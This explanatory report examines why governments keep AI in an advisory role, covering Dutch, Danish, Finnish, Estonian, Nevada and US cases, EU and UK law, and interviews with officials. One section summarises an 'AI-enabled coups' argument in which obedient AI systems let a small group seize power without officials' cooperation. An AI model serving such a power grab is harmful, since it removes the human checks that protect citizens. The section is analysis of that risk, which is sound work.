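# Why government agencies keep AI in an advisory role, and how they test automation for later use

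## What it means for AI to advise rather than decide

Government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, what a house is worth for tax, and which driver pays a fine. Many agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in an advisory role, in which the system supplies a summary, a score or a recommendation and an official makes the decision. Under full automation, a system makes and issues the decision without a person considering the case first.

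*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions on Dutch student grants changed over several decades, from officials deciding alone, to a computer advising them, to a computer deciding. In the early 1960s, an official judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, then set the amount. The official might telephone the student, ask the dean about academic progress, or guess the income of parents who ran a small shop and kept no proper accounts. By the early 1980s, a computer worked out a decision that the official could do little more than accept or reject. Officials were still formally responsible for the assessment, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed the student's form into a computer, which made the decision and printed it. A person looked at the application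 only if the student objected.

The arrangement of the early 1980s is an early example of what agencies now call a human in the loop, in which a person must act before the output takes effect. Nevada has built a current example with Google, an AI tool for unemployment benefit appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that hearings take place on Zoom and that the system compares the transcript with similar cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. An appeals referee checks the findings and the legal references. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported a promise that a human would make the final decision. In its own account on the website of NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers, Nevada says the tool is meant to take over the laborious parts of case review and leave referees more time for legal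 interpretation.

### Four stages that an agency can automate separately

Calling a process "automated" doesn't specify which part a machine performs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each stage to a different degree. The Dutch grants fit the scheme roughly as follows.

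| Stage | Official alone (before the mid-1960s) | Official with a computer's proposal (early 1980s) | Computer alone (after 1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Official, by file, telephone and personal contact | Official, with standard forms and stored records | Clerks, typing in students' forms |
| Analysing it | Official | Computer | Computer |
| Choosing | Official, with a superior's signature | Computer proposes, official accepts or rejects | Computer |
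| Acting | Official issues the decision | Computer prints the decision | Computer prints the decision |

Information gathering was the last stage to be automated. For about ten years after 1986, agency staff typed in data while the computer made the decision that had once required professional judgement. Applicants began to enter their own data only after a reorganisation around 1996, with income figures supplied by the tax authorities. The stages of a process therefore need not be automated in the order they occur, and the amount of human labour involved is a poor indicator of whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

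Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. They proposed judging a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. By that standard, an agency that adds a recommendation to an official's screen has changed the official's job, and needs to find out how well officials work with the recommendation.

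### How advice shapes the choice

In Nevada, the referee keeps the third stage, the decision, but the AI tool now handles most of the first two. According to The Nevada Independent, the tool reviews everything from the hearing and checks the relevant laws, tasks that the state had previously given only to people, and then produces a ruling for the referee to sign off. If a claimant mentions, forty minutes into a hearing, that her employer had changed her shifts before she resigned, and the tool's summary leaves this out, a referee who relies on the summary will not weigh it. The referee still makes the choice, but the selection of material has largely determined it. This can happen even to a careful reader, and it is a separate problem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

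How much this matters depends on what else the official can see. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, pointed out that a model works only from its input data, while a human decision-maker may also observe the situation directly. They used the term "unknown knowns" for things the person knows that are outside the machine's scope. A referee who conducted the hearing has some of these, but an official who first sees the case as a one-page summary has very few and can do little more than check whether the summary is internally consistent.

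A tool can have this kind of influence without recommending any outcome. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examines a Danish municipality that assesses whether people on long-term sick leave can return to work. Public servants handle every case and speak with the people concerned fairly often, while the system compiles the data and suggests the next procedural step. The paper describes authority over these decisions as shared between the public servant and the system. That seems right, because the order of the steps influences what public servants learn about a case and when.

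The phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide whether an AI advises or decides. *Humanwashing*, a critique from 2026, traces the phrase to the remote control of robots, where sensor readings go to an operator and instructions go back to the machine. It separates automation that supplies information, "albeit curated information", from automation that issues directives. It also argues that a loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems, because their information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely return to them. Preece and colleagues had drawn public decisions as such a loop, with the results of each action feeding back into the training data. An agency could build that loop, but requiring a person to click "approve" does not create it or establish how much of the case the person has seen.

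### Rules, learned models and agents

Very different kinds of AI systems can give this advice. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes by what each allows officials, citizens and auditors to do.

Hand-coded, or rule-based, systems apply conditions that people write, such as an income limit. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to determine eligibility for public benefits. Someone can read every rule in the system and still miss what effect a rule will have. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment ineligible for a benefit, which may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

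Three of the five classes are learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A "glass-box" model is simple enough for experts to inspect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which factors raise a score. A "black-box" model, such as a deep neural network, is hard even for experts to inspect, so they have to test it by observing its behaviour. General-purpose systems, which include large language models, are black boxes that an outside company has trained on broad data and that an agency then adapts. They are easy to adopt, and agencies may be tempted to use them without testing. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

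The fifth class is agents. An agent is usually a language model with access to other software. It pursues a goal through a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction, so that it can query the state's data systems by itself to answer a citizen.

These distinctions affect what an advisory role involves. A score of 17 gives an official a single number to consider alongside the file. A language model gives paragraphs of reasons, which can persuade the reader even if they don't reflect how the model produced its output. An agent may have taken a dozen steps before a person looks, so there may be no single output to review. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move from checking results to monitoring the system while it runs. They also found that research has lagged behind these developments.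 Of the 91 influential papers on AI in government that they examined, 55% gave too little detail to identify the kind of system studied, 11 clearly studied general-purpose systems, and none studied agents. A finding about how officials treat "AI advice" is therefore quite likely to come from research on risk scores.

### Discretion

Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes in a case. It has long marked the practical limit of automation because, as Bovens and Zouridis explain, a programmer can write a decision tree only for laws that have an if/then form. For example, if the applicant is under a certain age and the parents earn less than a certain sum, then the grant is a set amount. Other laws only list the interests that the official must weigh.

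Denmark and Finland both divide cases this way. In three of the four Danish policy areas that Roehl and Crompvoets examined (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), systems make 70 to 80% of decisions with no public servant involved, although two of the three systems were still being introduced at the time. When a case calls for discretion or essential data are missing, the system passes it to a public servant with suggested steps, and the case later returns to the system for further processing. The Finnish benefits agency, Kela, automates a decision only if it can settle the matter beyond dispute from the legislation and the facts it holds. Finnish law also allows an authority to let a system conclude a matter after an official has reviewed the facts that need case-by-case consideration, according to *Instructions and support*, guidance on Työmarkkinatori, Finland's public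 employment website. This nearly reverses the advisory role, because the official supplies the judgement and the system issues the decision.

Legislators can make a decision easier to automate by removing officials' discretion over it. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed fines, and a computer could handle nearly all of them from camera images. A missing sign could no longer reduce the fine. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law did not permit a reduction and the collection agency had no means of making one.

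Automation also shifts some discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the software. Designers must decide what a vague term in a statute means before software can apply it, and their reading then governs every case. A misreading therefore affects everyone the rule covers, rather than only the people in one official's caseload. The designers of the student grant system, for example, chose a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

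When Dutch officials had more discretion, they did not always use it kindly. They sometimes gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department concluded that an applicant could pay for university without help because the student had arrived by car. Anyone who defends human judgement in these decisions has to account for such cases.

### An advisory role as a choice

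Older software could not weigh interests, so decisions that required discretion needed a person. Language models have weakened that need. Whether a worker had good reason to resign is hard to settle with a decision tree, but a model can read the transcript and draft a reasoned answer. Current agents can also look up records, call other software, and write and send a letter without a person directing each step. In Nevada the tool already drafts the ruling but lacks the authority to issue it. Issuing decisions is the easiest of the four stages to automate, as the Dutch computer of 1986 shows.

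Other agencies have also chosen where to limit AI's role in decisions. Finland's Kela does not use rules based on machine learning in its automated decisions. The Danish tax administration uses machine learning in property valuation, an area with about 1.7 million decisions a year, most fully automated. The tasks differ, since valuing a house is an estimate and entitlement to a benefit is supposed to follow from a rule, but both countries had the technology available.

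An AI system can be able to make decisions without reliably making good ones. Rystrøm and colleagues report that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well AI agents perform administrative tasks, and that the agents' abilities are uneven, which makes failures hard to predict. An agency may keep its AI in an advisory role because of this uncertainty, to comply with a legal limit, or to protect itself from blame.

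The first question is why agencies stop short of full automation, and whether their reasons would still hold if AI were more accurate. The second is what the trials that many agencies are running can establish, since the results could later support giving AI more authority. Some officials and researchers add that preparation should start now, because a crisis may demand decisions faster than people can make them. Whether crises justify starting early depends partly on the answers to the first two questions.

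## Legal and constitutional reasons for a human decision-maker

Many agencies keep an official in charge because the law requires one, or because their lawyers doubt that a court would accept a decision made without one. Most of the legal reasons come from doctrines that judges developed before computers. They concern who holds a power, how that person uses it, what explanation the citizen gets, and who is responsible for a wrong decision. More accurate AI would weaken only some of these reasons.

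### Who holds the power

A statute usually gives a power to a specific person or body, such as a minister, a council or an appeals referee. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) told government lawyers that the person named in the statute should not hand the decision to someone else, because that person could then avoid responsibility for it. The *Carltona* doctrine, from a 1943 English case, relaxes this rule for ministers by letting civil servants decide in their name. Sales warned that nobody can assume the doctrine also covers software, since Parliament passed most of the relevant statutes without automated decisions in mind. An agency probably avoids this difficulty if it uses AI only to help an official who still makes the decision.

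Courts may also doubt that a computer's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian case, a tax officer typed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt if the taxpayer paid a lump sum by a set date. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office because nobody there had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion.

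This objection applies however good the software is. The Australian letter would have failed the same test even if its contents had been sensible. But legislators can remove the problem with one clause, and Australia's social security law already treats a computer's decision as the responsible official's.

### Discretion, reasons and responsibility

An official who has discretion must use it. English courts let an agency adopt a general policy, but the official must stay willing to listen to someone who says the policy shouldn't apply to them. Lawyers call a failure to do so "fettering" discretion, and it can happen even when a person signs every decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a decision-maker who could choose among several outcomes but sets up a yes/no process that follows an algorithm's recommendation. Sales suggested that, where the law grants discretion, courts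 may accept AI only as an aid, for instance to flag cases that need a closer look. Sales would expect the official to exercise real oversight, have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and consider all the relevant data.

The argument depends on the machine being rigid. Sales described systems that apply fixed criteria or one statistical model to everybody. That is a fair description of an income test or a risk score, but it fits a language model less well, because a language model can take account of circumstances its designers did not foresee. Sales also said in the November 2025 lecture that AI is poorly suited to judging whether someone is "of good character", but limited this claim to the present. Consistency also matters in English law. The Supreme Court has sometimes held that a person has a right to be judged under the policy the government has adopted, and software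 can apply a policy very consistently. Better AI could therefore resolve much of the worry about rigidity, but an agency would still need the legal power to let it decide.

Giving reasons is a harder problem for automated decisions. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, and courts usually imply one where a decision resembles a judge's. In *Doody*, a case about the minimum term a life prisoner must serve, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". An opaque model can't meet that demand directly, even if it writes fluent reasons. Courts already distrust reasons that officials write after a challenge begins, because even an honest official may shape them to fit the complaint. Sales thought courts should be somewhat more open to later explanations of automated decisions, but should examine them closely when the responsible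 official can't explain the result. However, people also rationalise their decisions, and a well-built system can leave a better record than an official's memory.

Someone must also answer for the result. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that gaps in a "patchy and confused" body of law can leave them without redress. AI agents make responsibility harder to trace. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whose legal authority it acted under or who is liable for the harm. They are promoting a legal registry they designed, so they have an interest in making the gap look large, but they can point to real harm from automated decisions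 without adequate legal control, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme. When an official signs a decision, a court and a complainant at least know who approved it, though that official may not have been able to spot the error.

Sales added a reason based on dignity. Fairness sometimes requires an oral hearing, partly because it produces information and partly because it gives the person affected the experience of being listened to by another human being, which greater accuracy cannot replace. That experience matters a good deal in an asylum interview but very little for a fixed speeding fine, where the driver never expected to meet anyone.

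### What the rules now permit

Legislators have addressed these concerns with different rules. Some ban full automation with listed exceptions, others allow it under certain conditions, and two of the rules below mainly regulate how agencies supervise AI.

| Rule | Date | Position on full automation |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 | Bans it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except where a contract requires it, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents |
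| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | In force since January 2017 | Permits it if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement |
| Finland: amended Administrative Procedure Act | In force since May 2023 | Permits it if nothing in the case still needs individual consideration and people wrote the rules in advance |
| France: Constitutional Council, decision 2018-765 DC | June 2018 | Permits it on conditions, and excludes algorithms that revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval |
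| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since April 2019, revised 2025 | Permits it at impact levels I and II, and requires a human final decision at levels III and IV |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Permits it with safeguards, and restricts it for sensitive data |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest | No general ban, but people must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
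| US: Memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | No general ban, but "high-impact" uses need minimum safeguards |

For government, Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a requirement to legislate first than to the ban on automated decisions it is often described as. A parliament can lift the ban for its own agencies by passing a law with suitable safeguards. The European Commission proposed loosening the article in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The campaign network EDRi objected, and *The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026) reported in March that a first compromise among member states had dropped the change. Member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the European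 Parliament. The original article therefore remains the law.

Germany, Finland and France each used the room that Article 22 leaves to national law to set a different limit on automated decisions. A German authority can generally let a computer issue a decision only if the decision follows strictly from the facts and involves no discretion. The authority must still consider any relevant facts a citizen raises that the automatic process would miss. The rules for tax and social security are more permissive, and let the computer decide unless something in the case gives an official a reason to step in.

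Finland's 2023 law on automated decisions followed a deputy parliamentary ombudsman's finding in 2019 that the tax administration had been automating decisions without a sufficient basis in law. The Finnish constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and it was unclear who answered for a decision that no official had made. The law requires an authority to formally approve a system before using it and to settle who is responsible for it. People must write the decision rules in advance, so machine-learning models cannot make the decisions. Anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision can ask for reconsideration free of charge.

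The French ruling is about keeping control of the software. The Constitutional Council upheld a law that let agencies automate individual decisions, provided that the agency discloses the use of an algorithm, the person can appeal, and the agency doesn't rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. It excluded systems that rewrite their own rules without the agency's control and approval. A language model that an agency tests and then leaves unchanged might be allowed under that rule. It would be less likely to meet another of the Council's conditions, which requires the agency to understand the processing well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case.

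A Canadian directive requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, from brief, easily reversed effects to irreversible ones. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so keeping AI in an advisory role doesn't exempt a department. Because the level depends mainly on the consequences for the people affected, greater accuracy alone would not permit a system to make the final decision at the higher levels.

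The UK has moved furthest towards permission. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, require an organisation that automates a significant decision to tell the person about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve. Parallel provisions for the police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a legal effect as significant only if it is adverse. These rules do not answer Sales's question about power, because a council can comply with data protection law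 and still lack the legal authority to let software decide.

The UK safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement". Under draft guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must look at the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have authority to change the outcome. The review must happen in every case, before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

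In its draft, the regulator says that software that merely applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. This could matter a lot for benefits, because the same draft treats the refusal of a benefit as a legal effect. If a computer refuses a claim because income is £1 over the limit, it is not obvious which passage applies.

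Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It doesn't require a person to make each decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that this kind of oversight suits AI agents, which developers build to work largely without people.

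### When advice counts as a decision

Laws aimed at decisions made "solely" by machine have a weak point, because an agency can put a person at the end of the process and say that the person decided. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a Council of Europe study, warned that this person may "rubber stamp" the output for lack of time, context or skill, or may follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

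The EU Court of Justice ruled on a version of this problem on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

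The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that a computer had produced this score. To assess its effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to say.

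Suppose a tax office sends a benefits agency a fraud score, and officials stop payments to nearly everyone above a threshold. After the SCHUFA ruling, the tax office is probably making automated decisions, even though a benefits official signs every letter, and it needs a law that authorises them. The ruling is less clear about a tool that an agency runs for its own staff. The gap in legal protection that concerned the Court is smaller there, because one body holds both the model and the file, but the Court's finding about the score's effect would still apply. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but older UK guidance took a similar approach. The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?* told organisations to identify the step that "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person.

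The legal question therefore depends on how officials behave. To show that its staff really decide, an agency will need figures on how often they depart from the tool's advice. Those figures are ambiguous. If officials agree with the tool 97% of the time, they may be deferring to it, or it may be right that often. Agencies have a financial reason to care which is true. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

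### What the official must find out about the tool

The UK's new safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty partly covers these cases. The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left very little time to choose their pupils. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

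The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection process without them.

Huq applies this to AI, arguing that an authority that relies substantially on a recommendation must make reasonable inquiries into the system's suitability and reliability, and that these should go further the more it relies on the system. For example, a housing officer might read a tenant's file carefully but then follow a risk rating without knowing whether anyone has tested the tool on that kind of tenancy. The officer would have inquired into the case but not into the tool. The law firm Browne Jacobson takes a similar view in *AI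 in local decision making*, warning that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

No judgment that Huq cites applies the duty to an AI tool, and the duty is fairly weak. The authority chooses how much to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore wants judges to scrutinise decisions more closely where AI contributes significantly to them, especially when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is enough, because information about a tool becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on it heavily. That seems right in principle, but an authority that had read the vendor's accuracy figures and asked a few questions might well pass that test. Under Sales's more specific version, courts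 would check whether the decision-maker considered how the system performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and what it leaves out.

A caseworker with forty files can't investigate a model's training data, so in practice the agency would have to test the tool and tell its staff where it fails. An agency that keeps an official in charge may therefore still have a duty to do much of the testing that full automation would require. British lawyers are starting to examine particular tools on public law grounds, as in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, has also taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

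### Human review as a way out of safeguards

In the United States, the safeguards an agency must apply depend partly on how it classifies its AI tools. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

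Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using human review to avoid these duties. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. DHS's public inventory lists several immigration enforcement tools of kinds that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. DHS says these tools are not high-impact, because it does not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions or taking action. One example is a border surveillance tower that detects objects, judges whether they are likely to be people and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it was trained to detect is in view.

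Froude answers that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go, and no agent reviews what the system doesn't flag. More generally, Froude argues that people can't set aside an output once they have seen it, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do.

Neither side's test fits the memorandum well. A tool can be "a principal basis" for an action without being the only one, so it isn't enough for DHS to say that its staff don't rely on it fully. But if every output that influences an official were a principal basis, the word "principal" would add nothing, and even a search engine would qualify. The tower is a borderline case. Its alerts determine where agents go, but agents who arrive can see for themselves whether anyone is there and what that person is doing. An app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to map potential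 deportation targets looks like a stronger example, because an officer at the door can't easily check why the software selected that address.

The UK and US rules both give agencies an incentive to find that a person was sufficiently involved in a decision. An agency that shows this avoids safeguards that would otherwise apply, and the agency itself first judges whether the involvement was sufficient. Canada's directive does not create this incentive, because it applies to advice as well as decisions.

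### Officials as a check on power

Another argument is constitutional, and would apply even if AI made every individual decision well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI systems do that work and obey whoever controls them, a small group could act without persuading anyone else.

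On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers still managed to meet and vote against the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

Officials often don't refuse orders, so their ability to refuse is an unreliable check. In the autumn of 1940, the German occupiers of the Netherlands required civil servants to declare whether they were Jewish. Almost all completed the form, and the occupiers used the answers to dismiss Jewish civil servants. An official who refuses can lose their job or suffer worse, and one who handles a single step of a process may not see what the whole process is for.

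Officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders can still be a useful safeguard, even if most of them would comply. Enough officials in the right places have to refuse, and a leader who can't tell in advance who will do so has a reason to be careful. Developers could also build AI to reject unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened clerk. But whoever controls the system may be able to change every copy at once, whereas a government that wants ten thousand officials to break the law has to persuade or replace a great many of them.

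The argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others, because automating arrest, detention or deportation gives a government far more power over its opponents than automating property valuation does. The argument also depends on officials seeing enough of a case to recognise an unlawful order, and a person approving a list of names on a screen may not see enough.

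## What officials and the public say about automated decisions

The law leaves agencies a lot of choice about what to automate. In Estonia, a computer awards family allowances once parents register a birth, but officials still calculate old-age pensions by hand. To learn why officials automate some decisions and not others, researchers have mostly interviewed them in small studies. Interviews can reveal reasons that aren't in any statute, but not how many officials share them.

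### Who the researchers interviewed

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who govern or use AI in British public services, including policymakers, council staff and people from charities. The online interviews, held between June and August 2025, lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers paid particular attention to support for children with special educational needs, where councils have strict legal duties and little money. They recruited participants through their own networks and targeted invitations, then asked them to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of people already interested in the subject.

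In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) sought out the people who decide whether an agency adopts AI. They found 19 American state, city and county agencies that had used or considered AI in services such as child welfare, and three agreed to take part. Contacts there put forward 16 interviewees: six leaders, six researchers and developers, and four people who did or managed front-line work. Most interviewees wanted their agency to use more AI.

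*Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Münster in Germany, draws on interviews with ten welfare officials, two in Denmark and the rest in Estonia. Huynh sent more than 900 emails to find them. The officials ranked the values that mattered most in their work, such as justice or efficiency, then imagined a more automated future and ranked them again. The interviews were in English, which discouraged some officials, and no second researcher checked Huynh's interpretation of the transcripts.

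### The reasons officials give

Most of the reasons fall under six headings.

| Reason | UK (Lyu and colleagues) | US (Kawakami and colleagues) | Estonia and Denmark (Huynh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Unclear who is liable | Lawsuits against the agency | Duty to explain a refusal |
| Case complexity | Support must fit each child | Scores may miss what caseworkers know | Needs that emerge in conversation |
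| Poor data | Unrepresentative training data | Inconsistent records | Missing or paper records |
| Fear of error | A wrong summary of a care assessment | Wrong scores quoted in court | Wrong proposals to stop payments |
| Staff acceptance | Fear for jobs | Extra work, distrust of algorithms | Loss of professional judgement |
| Public trust | Parents' fear of standardised plans | Little contact with the public | Clients' trust and digital skills |

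The clearest recurring concerns are accountability, complexity and error, although officials in different places meant different things by accountability. British interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI often lacks the authority or ability to act. Estonian and Danish officials thought more about the applicant. They have to explain refusals by phone or email, so they need to understand the logic of any system behind them.

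Concerns in the American agencies were often about lawsuits. Some leaders and developers said attorneys had advised them against building a new decision tool because its output could become evidence against the agency. One front-line worker had tested a tool for deciding when children in care could return home. The worker expected attorneys to quote a favourable score even where caseworkers knew of drug use or violence in the home. Keeping the tool in an advisory role doesn't remove that risk, because the score stays on file even when an official overrules it.

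Huynh's interviewees differed on how much to automate, depending on the complexity of their work. Officials who handle benefits were open to more automation because criteria such as income and residence are easy to check, and because they thought applying rules consistently was fairer to applicants. They still wanted people to oversee the system. Officials who handle homelessness, disability or child custody thought software should only assist them, because much of what they need to know comes from conversations and home visits. Tallinn's transport service for people with disabilities is an exception that supports their explanation. Its criteria are simple, and the system already proposes an approval or refusal for an official to confirm.

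British interviewees made a similar point about special educational needs, where the law requires individual plans. One said parents' biggest fear was that all the plans would start to look the same.

The Estonian officials complained, in part, that existing systems could not interpret a client's complicated life or pick up nonverbal cues. Language models have probably weakened the first objection, but they still depend on someone visiting the home and writing down what they see.

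Poor data can prevent agencies from automating a decision even when the rules are simple. The criteria for Estonian pensions, for example, are straightforward, but many claimants worked in the Soviet era, and their employment records exist only on paper, often in handwritten Russian. Officials have to collect, translate and add up the entries themselves. Software that reads handwriting could remove part of that obstacle.

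Estonia's unemployment service uses an AI tool called OTT to score jobseekers so that consultants can see who needs the most help. In feedback data that Huynh cites, 93% of the consultants found its scores accurate. The tool plays a much smaller part when the client is struggling with addiction or has just left prison, because the state's databases hold too little about what keeps that person out of work. Consultants gather that information in repeated meetings instead.

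An interviewee in Britain told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise a care assessment. The summary had completely different content from the assessment. The social worker noticed the error, but the interviewee thought the person being assessed might otherwise not have received the right care plan.

Interviewees cited this case as a reason to keep a human in the loop, and it does show a person catching a serious mistake. But it is a second-hand account of one case, and interviewees could not have told a similar story about a mistake that nobody noticed. The AI was also already in an advisory role, since it had only summarised a document, and the error would have reached the care plan through a human decision.

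The Estonian system for work ability benefits sometimes proposed ending payments when a person's job contract ended, without accounting for other ways the person might still qualify, such as owning a business. It also missed cases where a new ground for the benefit began within 14 days of the old one ending. An official reviews the system's proposals on the first day of each month and can correct them. These errors follow a pattern, so programmers could fix the rule once they knew about them. Errors in a language model's summaries may not follow a pattern, which makes it harder to remove the human check.

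American leaders and developers tended to think that front-line workers distrusted AI because they didn't understand it or feared for their jobs, and described trying to "convince" them. The front-line workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met were more concerned about the work the tools created. A model needs consistent data, but agencies differ in what they record, and somebody has to type it all in. One worker resented being told that staff only had to push a button. Only a handful of front-line staff took part, but a manager could check their specific complaint, and more explanation of how algorithms work would not have resolved it.

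In the same research, a front-line worker said that colleagues piloting a tool ran it without judging whether its output was any good. The worker suggested that they might have been short of time, afraid of insulting the developers, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. An agency would learn very little from a lack of complaints in such a pilot.

British council staff also feared for their jobs, but many were already using AI. One interviewee said that well over a thousand users a month visited ChatGPT from a council's network, and others said staff pasted in confidential case notes. People can evidently object to AI making decisions and still want to use it in their own work, whether or not they have permission.

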